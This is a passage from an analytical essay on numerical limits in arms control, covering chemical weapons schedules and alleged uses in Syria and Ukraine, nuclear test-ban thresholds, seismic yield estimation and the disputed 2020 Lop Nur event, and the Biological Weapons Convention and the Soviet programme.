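The compromise left some issues unresolved. The Convention never defines "method of warfare", and the United States still claims some of Ford's exceptions. Herbicides appear only in the preamble, which recognises that other agreements and principles of law prohibit their use as a method of warfare.

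### What the thresholds do

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, cannot inspect every laboratory and fertiliser plant. The Convention therefore sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules and requires sites to declare their work with them above certain amounts. These are the main thresholds, though lower ones apply to a few of the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2.

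| | Examples | A site must declare if in a year it |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1:** little or no commercial use | Sarin, mustard gas | makes more than 100 grams for research or medicine |
| **Schedule 2:** some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks but also a precursor of mustard gas | makes, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne |
| **Schedule 3:** large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics; chloropicrin, used to fumigate soil | makes more than 30 tonnes |

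The declaration threshold for Schedule 3 is 300,000 times the one for Schedule 1, because industry makes phosgene in bulk and has almost no use for sarin. A factory may lawfully make 29 or 31 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics, but it must declare production only in the second case. If it puts 1 kilogram into a shell, it has made a chemical weapon, and being under 30 tonnes is no defence. A laboratory may make 90 grams of sarin for medical research without declaring it, but the same amount meant for a murder is a weapon.

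The figures determine who has to report, much as the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium determines how thoroughly its inspectors must check. The Convention's one real ceiling limits a state to 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, which may be held only for permitted purposes, never for weapons.

Thresholds leave gaps. Ten plants that each make 29 tonnes of phosgene would produce 290 tonnes in total, and none would have to declare it. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments that suspected another member may have feared being wrong or facing a demand in return.

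### Iraq, Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Iraq used gas against Iran on a large scale in the 1980s. By most accounts it began with tear gas in 1982, moved to mustard gas in 1983 and used tabun in 1984, the first known use of a nerve agent in battle. United Nations investigators confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun that year, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until 1986. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of people.

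The interest view predicts that others will copy a breach that works and has few consequences. Weekly, writing that year, did see chemical weapons spreading dramatically among poorer countries. But five years later governments signed a much stronger ban. Price, interviewed for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, noted that Iraq refused to admit using gas. Defenders of gas in the First World War had argued that it was more humane than bayonets and shells. Price suggested that Iraq's denials helped to confirm that using gas was aberrant. They may also have been an easy way to avoid punishment.

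Syria tested the Convention itself. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed roughly 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Convention the next month. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In October, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and the outcry was widespread. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that many commentators agreed, even though the threatened strikes never came and prosecutions looked unlikely.

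This was too hopeful, because Assad's forces went on to use both chlorine and sarin. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, so Syria had not needed to declare ordinary stocks of it. Dropping it from a helicopter was still plainly illegal. The United States launched missile strikes after attacks in 2017 and 2018, the second time with Britain and France. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights. According to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, by January 2026 the OPCW's investigators had issued five reports identifying those responsible for seven cases.

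The extent of Syria's concealment became clearer only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that it had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared (OPCW, 2026). Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets the same month. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). Syria had originally declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, all unfilled. Syria's limit had clearly been zero since 2013, but inspectors could not check it properly until Syria had a government that wanted them to.

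The Novichok poisonings were much smaller, and the poisoners probably hoped to remain unidentified. Britain blames Russian operatives for the 2018 attack in Salisbury, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain also says that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020 and was "highly likely" killed with another toxin, epibatidine, in 2024. Russia denies involvement. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack, a strong response to an attempted assassination, but this did not prevent the attack on Navalny two years later.

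### Tear gas in Ukraine

The largest alleged breach today involves tear gas, whose use in Vietnam divided governments. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear-gas grenades from drones to force soldiers out of trenches and shelters so that Russian troops can shoot them. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had increased these attacks when it failed to win quickly, and had brought in a new type of grenade at the end of 2023.

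The OPCW has confirmed only part of this. In November 2024 it announced that two independent laboratories had found CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. Ukraine had collected the samples and handed them over (OPCW, 2024). The OPCW team had no mandate to assign blame (Reuters, *Tear gas used on Ukraine battlefield, chemical weapons agency finds*). A second visit covered three incidents in October 2024, and the laboratories again found CS (OPCW, 2025). Russia questioned whether Ukraine had kept the samples secure (Arms Control Today, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). A third report followed in June 2025.

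On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation, conducted with the OPCW's help, that traced the first of these grenades to Russian forces. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which investigators say shows the drone dropping the grenade. Ukraine also says that a Russian state arms company mass-produces such grenades and sends them to a military arsenal, which supplies units at the front (UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*). If that is right, it is strong evidence that the grenades are meant for use in war, because there would be no reason to send police grenades to front-line units through a military arsenal.

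Eight days later, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators (Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). Russia denies using banned weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

Chloropicrin would be a more serious breach. Armies used it as a choking agent in the First World War, and it is too harmful to pass as ordinary tear gas. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it, and Britain later did the same. That same May, the OPCW called the allegations of chemical use in the war "insufficiently substantiated" (Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*). Its laboratories have since confirmed CS, but the OPCW has published no comparable finding for chloropicrin. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using it, and claims to have found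 chloropicrin grenades in Ukrainian positions (TVC's *Москва представила в ОЗХО новые данные о химоружии Украины*).

Ukraine's totals suggest that the attacks became more frequent and then less frequent. Ukraine counted more than 4,600 cases between February 2023 and October 2024, a total of more than 12,500 by March 2026 (Ukraine (2026)), and more than 14,000 by November 2026. That is about 220 a month in the first period, nearly 500 in the second and about 200 in the third. The figures are rough and come from one side in the war, and they may reflect changes in how soldiers report attacks. About 3,000 of the 14,000 incidents left troops needing medical care.

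### Did the blurred edges lead to wider use?

The idea that using tear gas leads to using lethal gas has some support. Irritants came before chlorine in 1914 and 1915, and before mustard gas in Iraq's war with Iran. But Germany and Iraq both had strong military reasons to use deadlier chemicals, and might have done so anyway. American forces used tear gas for years in Vietnam without moving on to lethal gas. In Syria, Assad's forces partly reversed the order, relying heavily on chlorine after giving up most of their declared sarin programme.

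There is better evidence that permitting one use of tear gas makes other uses easier. In Vietnam, the comparison with policing helped officials justify tear gas, which troops then used to prepare for killing. The law is clearer in Ukraine, because Russia has accepted a treaty that forbids tear gas as a method of warfare. But the treaty's exception for policing lets factories make the grenades openly and arsenals stock them without breaking the rule. Foreign governments may also react less strongly to tear gas than to sarin. A total ban would make production and stockpiling illegal too, but few police forces would accept one, and some might use more bullets instead.

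So the limit probably does not have to be zero for every chemical. An exception can last if it depends on a visible difference, such as that between a riot and a battlefield, but it will still help a dishonest government hide its preparations. It is much less certain that an exception also leads to deadlier gas.

Russian orders and supply records could settle the question for Ukraine. Evidence that commanders treated CS as a minor matter, then asked for chloropicrin when soldiers with masks stopped leaving their trenches, would support the slippery-slope argument. If commanders had ordered both from the start, or had refused chloropicrin because it was a "real" chemical weapon, the exception for tear gas would look less dangerous. Without those records, investigators could check whether units that received the new grenades earlier also began confirmed chloropicrin attacks earlier. They would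 first need samples that the OPCW had collected itself.

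## How small a violation must be detectable? Limits on nuclear tests

Governments first banned nuclear tests in some places and allowed them in others. Later, they tried both a numerical threshold and a limit of zero.

### Why the 1963 treaty left underground tests alone

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. Tests in the air were easy to detect because aircraft could collect radioactive debris thousands of kilometres away. Underground tests were harder to identify because, from a distance, they look much like small earthquakes. The scientists proposed about 180 monitoring posts around the world. Even with these posts, they expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that could not be distinguished from a 5-kiloton explosion without an on-site inspection.

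This soon looked optimistic. American underground tests that October produced weaker signals than the scientists had assumed. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would shake the ground far less than the same bomb packed tightly in rock. Specialists call this decoupling. NNSA (2026), the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, compares it to stealth technology, which makes an aircraft look smaller on radar.

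In February 1960, President Eisenhower tried to avoid the problem by proposing to ban only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which his officials took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union was willing to accept this if both sides also suspended smaller tests for a few years. But relations collapsed in May, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

The two governments then quarrelled over inspections. The United States at first wanted about 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, but had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. He apparently believed that an American negotiator had said so few would be enough, and felt cheated when Washington asked for more. He also expected the inspectors to spy, an example of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Five would have been an obvious compromise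 between three and seven, but the two sides never reached it, which suggests that they disagreed less about the number than about having inspectors on Soviet soil at all.

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban all others in less than two weeks. Each side could check the air, the sea and space with its own aircraft, ships and satellites. Schelling's theory fits this deal in part, because nobody has to measure anything to apply a rule of "nothing in the atmosphere". But it doesn't explain why the negotiators left out underground tests, since "no tests" would have been even simpler. They left them out because they couldn't agree on inspections.

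The treaty also forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. Both superpowers later spread debris this way by accident, and neither treated it as the end of the treaty. Together they conducted more than a thousand underground tests after 1963. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

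### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to apply only from March 1976, which gave both sides time to test larger weapons first. Many seismologists thought they could monitor a much lower limit. The number 150 is fairly round, but less round than 100 or 200.

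Engineers cannot predict exactly how powerful a test will be, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. They also promised to exchange data on the rock at their test sites and on the yields of a few past explosions, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years. Both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime, but each had to judge the other's tests without the data that would have helped.

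In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous. Michael Krepon recalls in *The return of nuclear testing?*, Arms Control Wonk's collection of posts by specialists, that the treaty was by then stalled in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating".

### How the rock could make a lawful test look illegal

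Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude, which rises by one each time the ground movement grows tenfold. The formula depends on the rock. The main American test site, in Nevada, lies above hot rock that absorbs seismic waves, while the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan lay on cold, hard rock that carries them well. With *Y* as the yield in kilotons, widely used formulas are:

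- **Soviet site:** magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*
- **Nevada:** magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would calculate the logarithm of the yield as (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.67. The estimated yield would be about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

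| | Magnitude | Yield by the Soviet formula | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150-kiloton test at the Soviet site** | 6.08 | 150 kilotons | 467 kilotons |
| **150-kiloton test in Nevada** | 5.68 | 44 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

The official American estimates were less extreme. Government analysts had begun to correct for the difference in rock by the late 1970s, but many university seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields.

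Eisenhower's proposed limit of magnitude 4.75 would have been easy to check with a seismometer, but by the same formulas it would have allowed tests of about 11 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet site. The 1974 limit treated both sides equally, but neither side could measure compliance directly.

Even with the right formula, yield estimates contain random error. Suppose a state tests at 120 kilotons, and distant seismometers give an estimate within a factor of two of the true yield 95 per cent of the time. If the errors in the logarithm of the yield follow a bell curve, about 26 per cent of the estimates will be above the 150-kiloton limit. A state that obeys the limit but often tests near it will therefore repeatedly appear to break it. If the uncertainty falls to a factor of 1.3, only about 5 per cent of the estimates will be above the limit.

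### The joint experiment of 1988

The remedy was to measure a few explosions from close by. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the Soviet test site by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1988 the two governments arranged for American scientists to measure a Soviet test at the site itself and for Soviet scientists to measure an American test in Nevada.

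The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable down a hole a few metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from its speed, to within about 30 per cent by American estimates. Each side also recorded the explosions on distant seismometers. Once seismologists know the yield of one explosion at a site, they can correct the formula they use to estimate the yields of other explosions there.

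A protocol of June 1990 let each side measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and inspect the rock if the planned yield was above 35. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to 0, and it took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had held its last test on 24 October.

It took 16 years for the numerical threshold to become checkable, and Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation helped a great deal. He had already accepted intrusive inspections for missiles, and his predecessors might not have allowed the measurements, however well the cable worked. The Soviet Union also seems to have kept to the limit during the years when it was accused of breaking it. Most seismologists who later reviewed its tests found no clear pattern of breaches.

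### How negotiators reached zero

Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of several dozen states in Geneva. The five recognised nuclear powers had agreed that the ban should be comprehensive before they agreed on what it would cover. Most wanted it to allow some very small tests. In a hydronuclear experiment, for example, engineers alter a weapon so that its chain reaction starts but releases at most about as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT. They can use the result to check that a bomb would not explode in an accident.

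The five discussed their figures in private. Participants and close observers have since given roughly these:

| | Yield it reportedly wanted to permit |
|---|---|
| **United States** | 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT at first; in 1995 the Pentagon pressed for 500 tons |
| **Britain** | About 100 pounds (45 kilograms) |
| **Russia** | 10 tons |
| **France** | Between 100 and 300 tons, depending on the account |
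| **China** | No figure, but an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions |

Russia's figure was more than 5,000 times the first American one. Under a limit of 4 pounds, a country could run some safety experiments but learn little else, which suited the United States because it had already held more than a thousand tests. Under a limit of 500 tons, all five nuclear-weapon states could have gone on studying how weapons begin to explode, and the treaty would hardly have been a test ban. States without nuclear weapons had agreed in May 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in a briefing on nuclear testing, note that a promise to conclude the test ban by 1996 was part of that bargain. Those states would have had reason to feel cheated by a treaty that let the five continue testing.

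France broke the deadlock, partly because its plans for more nuclear tests had drawn protests around the world. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac had announced a last series of tests in the Pacific. On 10 August his government said it would support a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. The next day President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" treaty.

JASON, a panel of scientists who advised the US government, had made this easier for Clinton. It reported that the existing weapons were safe and reliable. Tests of up to 500 tons could help check the weapons as they aged, but only if the United States kept holding such tests, which would have turned the treaty into another threshold ban. Clinton also promised the weapons laboratories generous funding for computer simulations and experiments without a nuclear explosion. Britain soon followed, President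 Boris Yeltsin endorsed zero for Russia in April 1996, and China dropped its exception for peaceful explosions that June. India blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

This is probably the best evidence for Schelling's view in the history of arms control. The negotiators had lawyers, scientists and years to talk, so if anyone could have agreed on a limit above zero, they should have. They tried several and settled on zero. But they did so partly because the Americans had little to lose by it. The Americans had the most test data and the money for simulations, and their scientists had told them small tests were worth little. If JASON had reported that the weapons would soon fail without 500-ton tests, the simplicity of zero might not have mattered much.

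Even a zero-yield limit has a boundary that can be disputed, because the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the negotiators all understood the term to mean an explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Subcritical experiments, which blow up small amounts of plutonium without such a reaction, remain legal. An observer outside the tunnel may be unable to tell a subcritical experiment from a 4-pound hydronuclear test.

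Critics raised this problem when the treaty reached the US Senate in 1999. Six former defense secretaries warned that nobody could verify a ban on very low yields. Others suspected that Russia had a looser definition of zero and would keep conducting small tests while the United States kept its word. Stephen Ledogar, who had led the American negotiators, testified that Russia had plainly committed itself to banning explosions of even the slightest yield. His testimony answers the complaint that Russia never agreed to zero, but not the concern that it could cheat. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

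### What monitors can detect now

The treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 specific states and nine are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which the signatories set up to prepare for the treaty, nevertheless runs a worldwide network with 307 of its planned 337 facilities in operation. They monitor tremors, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive material in the air. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

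In October 2025 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, claimed in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". The following February he put the detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. His earlier claim was wrong about small tests, and it was unwise because the treaty's critics had already complained that such tests could go undetected.

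The detection limit is lower in some places. Seismologists can search new data for the pattern recorded from a past explosion. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, who thought this method might reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

In the preprint *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) used 76 known events as templates to search three days of recordings for events in a wide area around China's test site at Lop Nur. The CTBTO's catalogue for this area seems to be complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, and it listed one event in those three days. The search produced 30 candidates, which no analyst has yet checked. Most fell in working hours, probably because many came from mines. Monitors who use a more sensitive search therefore also have more innocent explosions to rule out.

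### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to the text of his speech in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), China had also prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling to hide its activities. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

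Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February he added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at about the time the Americans gave (Floyd, 2026). Both were far below 500 tonnes, and he said that nobody could judge their cause with confidence from this data alone. His first statement reported only that the network had found no proof, though some readers took it as a denial of the American claim.

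American officials rely mainly on a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur. Ten known Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 measured from 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake-safety group. Even the weakest of those tests moved the ground about 140 times as much as the tremor did. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that the tremor was anything but a single explosion.

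Independent seismologists are less sure. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the mix of seismic waves fit an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and natural earthquakes can produce a similar mix. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive either. A larger tremor 80 minutes later seems to have been an earthquake about 200 kilometres away.

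Yeaw put the yield at 10 tonnes, according to AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026). That estimate assumes the device was packed in hard rock below the water table. The old formulas, applied far below the yields they were meant for, give about 5 tonnes with the Soviet constants and 36 with the Nevada ones, so the estimate still depends on the rock.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the accusation. If China hid the test in a cavity, as Washington says, the device's yield was more than 10 tonnes. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, according to which the best decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The expected factor in hard rock was 20 to 40. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

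| Where the explosion took place | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield if it looks like 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| **Packed in hard rock** | None | 10 tonnes |
| **Tunnel-like cavity** | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| **Well-shaped cavity in hard rock** | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| **Cavity in salt** | 70 times | 700 tonnes |

China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and similar rock, so the case in the last row is unlikely. The other cases differ in military value. The National Academies thought that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, while tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs. A single weak tremor could come from a test in either range, or from something other than a nuclear test.

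### Testing "on an equal basis"

President Trump had announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant explosions, and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said that the tests would not include explosions (Star Tribune). Yeaw seemed to contradict Wright in February. He ruled out huge tests in the atmosphere but told his audience to look to China and Russia for the standard. The State Department had already accused Russia of very small tests, which Russia denies.

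Russia warned that an American test would set off a "domino effect". At the UN in late 2025, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the test ban treaty. In August 2026, Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, reported Yeaw's argument that suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations to resume explosive tests. Later that month the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that even considering resuming such tests was dangerous (Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

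The United States last conducted a nuclear explosion in 1992 and had announced no new one by the autumn of 2026. On 30 September that year, it set off a large chemical explosion in a cavity in Nevada to learn how to recognise decoupled tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's report on the experiment, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, noted that Washington had still not said clearly whether nuclear explosions would follow.

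"Equal basis" is a poor limit by Schelling's standards. It refers to explosions that China and Russia say never happened, at yields that only American intelligence agencies claim to know. Neither government could tell in advance whether an American test would be equal or an escalation. If all three countries began to match what they suspected of the others, they would probably have no clear place to stop below the old limit of 150 kilotons.

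### Would a detectable threshold have worked better?

If the negotiators of 1996 had set a limit of 500 tonnes, close to what the network can detect, a 10-tonne explosion at Lop Nur would have been legal, and nobody would have needed to argue about a magnitude of 2.75. Honest states could also have held the small tests that dishonest ones may be holding anyway. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, believes such tests would give the United States more information but are not needed to maintain its weapons.

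But a cheat could also use a cavity to evade a threshold. If the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40, an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons in hard rock would look like one of 500 tonnes. This would be difficult to arrange. Kitov estimates that hiding about 1 kiloton takes a cavity 20 metres in radius, and radioactive gas may still escape through cracks in the rock. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, 10 kilotons would need a radius of about 43 metres. Even so, the possibility of hiding a test this way would make the limit harder to check than it looks.

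A threshold would also make the evidence harder to use. An inspector who finds fresh debris from a nuclear explosion at a test site has found a breach of a ban, whatever the yield. Under a 500-tonne limit, the inspector would also have to show that the yield was 500 tonnes rather than 300, and arguments of that kind went on for years after 1974. The limit would also make tunnels, cavities and test devices lawful, as tear-gas grenades are under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A complete ban therefore makes small breaches harder to detect but much easier to prove once somebody has a sample.

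How much an undetected breach matters depends on its military value. Paul Nitze, the critic of Schelling's Berlin plan, later argued that verification was good enough if the United States could discover a militarily significant breach in time to respond. A 10-tonne test by a country that has already held 45 tests would probably not be militarily significant. A series of 400-tonne tests in cavities might well be, and present monitoring could miss them. The critics of 1999 were right about the detection gap, but a 500-tonne threshold would not have closed it.

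Better evidence about 2020 may still exist. Chinese seismic stations were much closer to Lop Nur than the one in Kazakhstan, and their recordings would help locate the tremor and show whether there were one or two events. The United States could also release the intelligence behind its claim about planned yields, though that might expose its sources. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted in February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

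Only radioactive debris would be close to conclusive. Xenon-133, the gas most useful to monitors, has a half-life of about five days, so any from 2020 has long since decayed. An underground nuclear explosion also leaves caesium-137 and strontium-90, which have half-lives of about 30 years, so inspectors who drilled in the right place could still find them.

The treaty allows such inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but only once it is in force. Even then, inspectors would have to choose between the two positions that Floyd published. These are about 59 kilometres apart, and an inspection area may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and be no more than 50 kilometres across. The real sources may be closer together, because the network cannot locate such small events precisely.

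Neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, so each is helping to keep out inspectors who might prove its claims. The two countries could begin checks without ratifying it. Kimball (2025), who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, proposes technical talks among the five nuclear powers on ways to build confidence about very small tests at their old sites. For instance, they could put radiation detectors beside one another's tunnels during subcritical experiments. The United States would have to accept the same detectors in Nevada as China did at Lop Nur. If China refused, that would not prove it tested in 2020, because it may have other secrets to protect at the site.

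## Can a ban last without inspection? Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has been in force since 1975 without any inspectors, while the test ban of 1996 has more than 300 monitoring stations but is not in force. Nearly every state belongs to the convention, and no member openly keeps biological weapons. But the Soviet Union, which helped write it, broke it on an enormous scale.

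### How the ban came about

In 1925 the Polish delegation at Geneva proposed extending the ban on gas to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and the conference agreed. German agents had infected some of the Allies' horses and mules during the First World War, but no army yet had a germ weapon it could use in battle, so governments were giving up very little. Japan, not yet a party to the Geneva Protocol, spread disease in Chinese towns from 1940. The Protocol allowed countries to develop biological weapons, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all did.

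According to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), both superpowers had advanced biological weapons capabilities by the late 1960s. The US Army was facing public criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and for the deaths of thousands of sheep near one of its testing grounds in Utah in March 1968, apparently from nerve agent. President Nixon's government began a review in May 1969. On 25 November he announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research, such as work on immunisation.

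Nixon justified this by the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the risk of global epidemics. When he spoke of weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", he was discussing chemical weapons and the Geneva Protocol, yet he kept the chemical stockpile and gave up the biological one. If disgust had driven the decision, he would probably have given up both.

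The American stockpile of biological weapons was supposed to deter a biological attack by threatening a reply in kind, but nuclear weapons could also deter one. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying privately that he would answer germs with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, argued that biological weapons might one day give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing, so a nuclear-armed country would be safer if nobody developed them.

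This argument from interest does not assume that the weapons were useless. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon closed the programme just as it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. The weapons added little to American power, but they might have made someone else much more powerful.

The announcement did not settle the status of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not multiply or pass from person to person, and the army wanted to treat them as chemicals. Officials considered keeping all toxins, keeping only those that chemists could synthesise, or keeping none. In February 1970 Nixon gave them all up. Schelling's reasoning fits this choice well, since no outsider could have told a lawful synthetic toxin from an identical one made by bacteria.

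Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, because talks on chemical weapons were stuck over inspection. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both together but agreed to a separate treaty in 1971. The superpowers dropped a provision in a British draft that would have let the United Nations investigate alleged use. The United States gave up little by accepting a ban without inspections, because it had already decided to destroy its own weapons.

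### A ban without a number

Article I of the Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection against disease and attack. It sets no numerical limit on those quantities. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted this purpose-based test, known as the general-purpose criterion. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver the germs and toxins for hostile purposes.

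No useful limit on quantity was available for biological weapons. A stock of eight kilograms of plutonium doesn't grow unless someone makes more in a reactor, so inspectors can learn something by weighing it. But microbes reproduce, and a stock that doubled every hour would be about a million times larger after 20 hours (2²⁰) if nothing limited its growth. A government could therefore stay below almost any limit until it decided to break it. A vaccine manufacturer may also have a good reason to grow far more of an organism than a weapons researcher needs for an experiment.

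The word "quantities" still sets some limit, because a state that holds far more of a dangerous organism than its vaccine industry could use would have to justify the excess. Defensive research is the hardest to judge, because a scientist who wants to protect soldiers against a weapon may first want to know how it performs. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. American officials considered this defensive and therefore legal, but some lawyers thought it broke the ban on delivery equipment.

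Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use, and nobody checked whether they did. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint to the Council in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an inquiry.

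### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Convention. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian pharmaceutical industry. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites in the late 1980s. Other estimates are lower, and defectors can exaggerate, but even with a third as many staff, the programme would have been much larger than the one Nixon closed.

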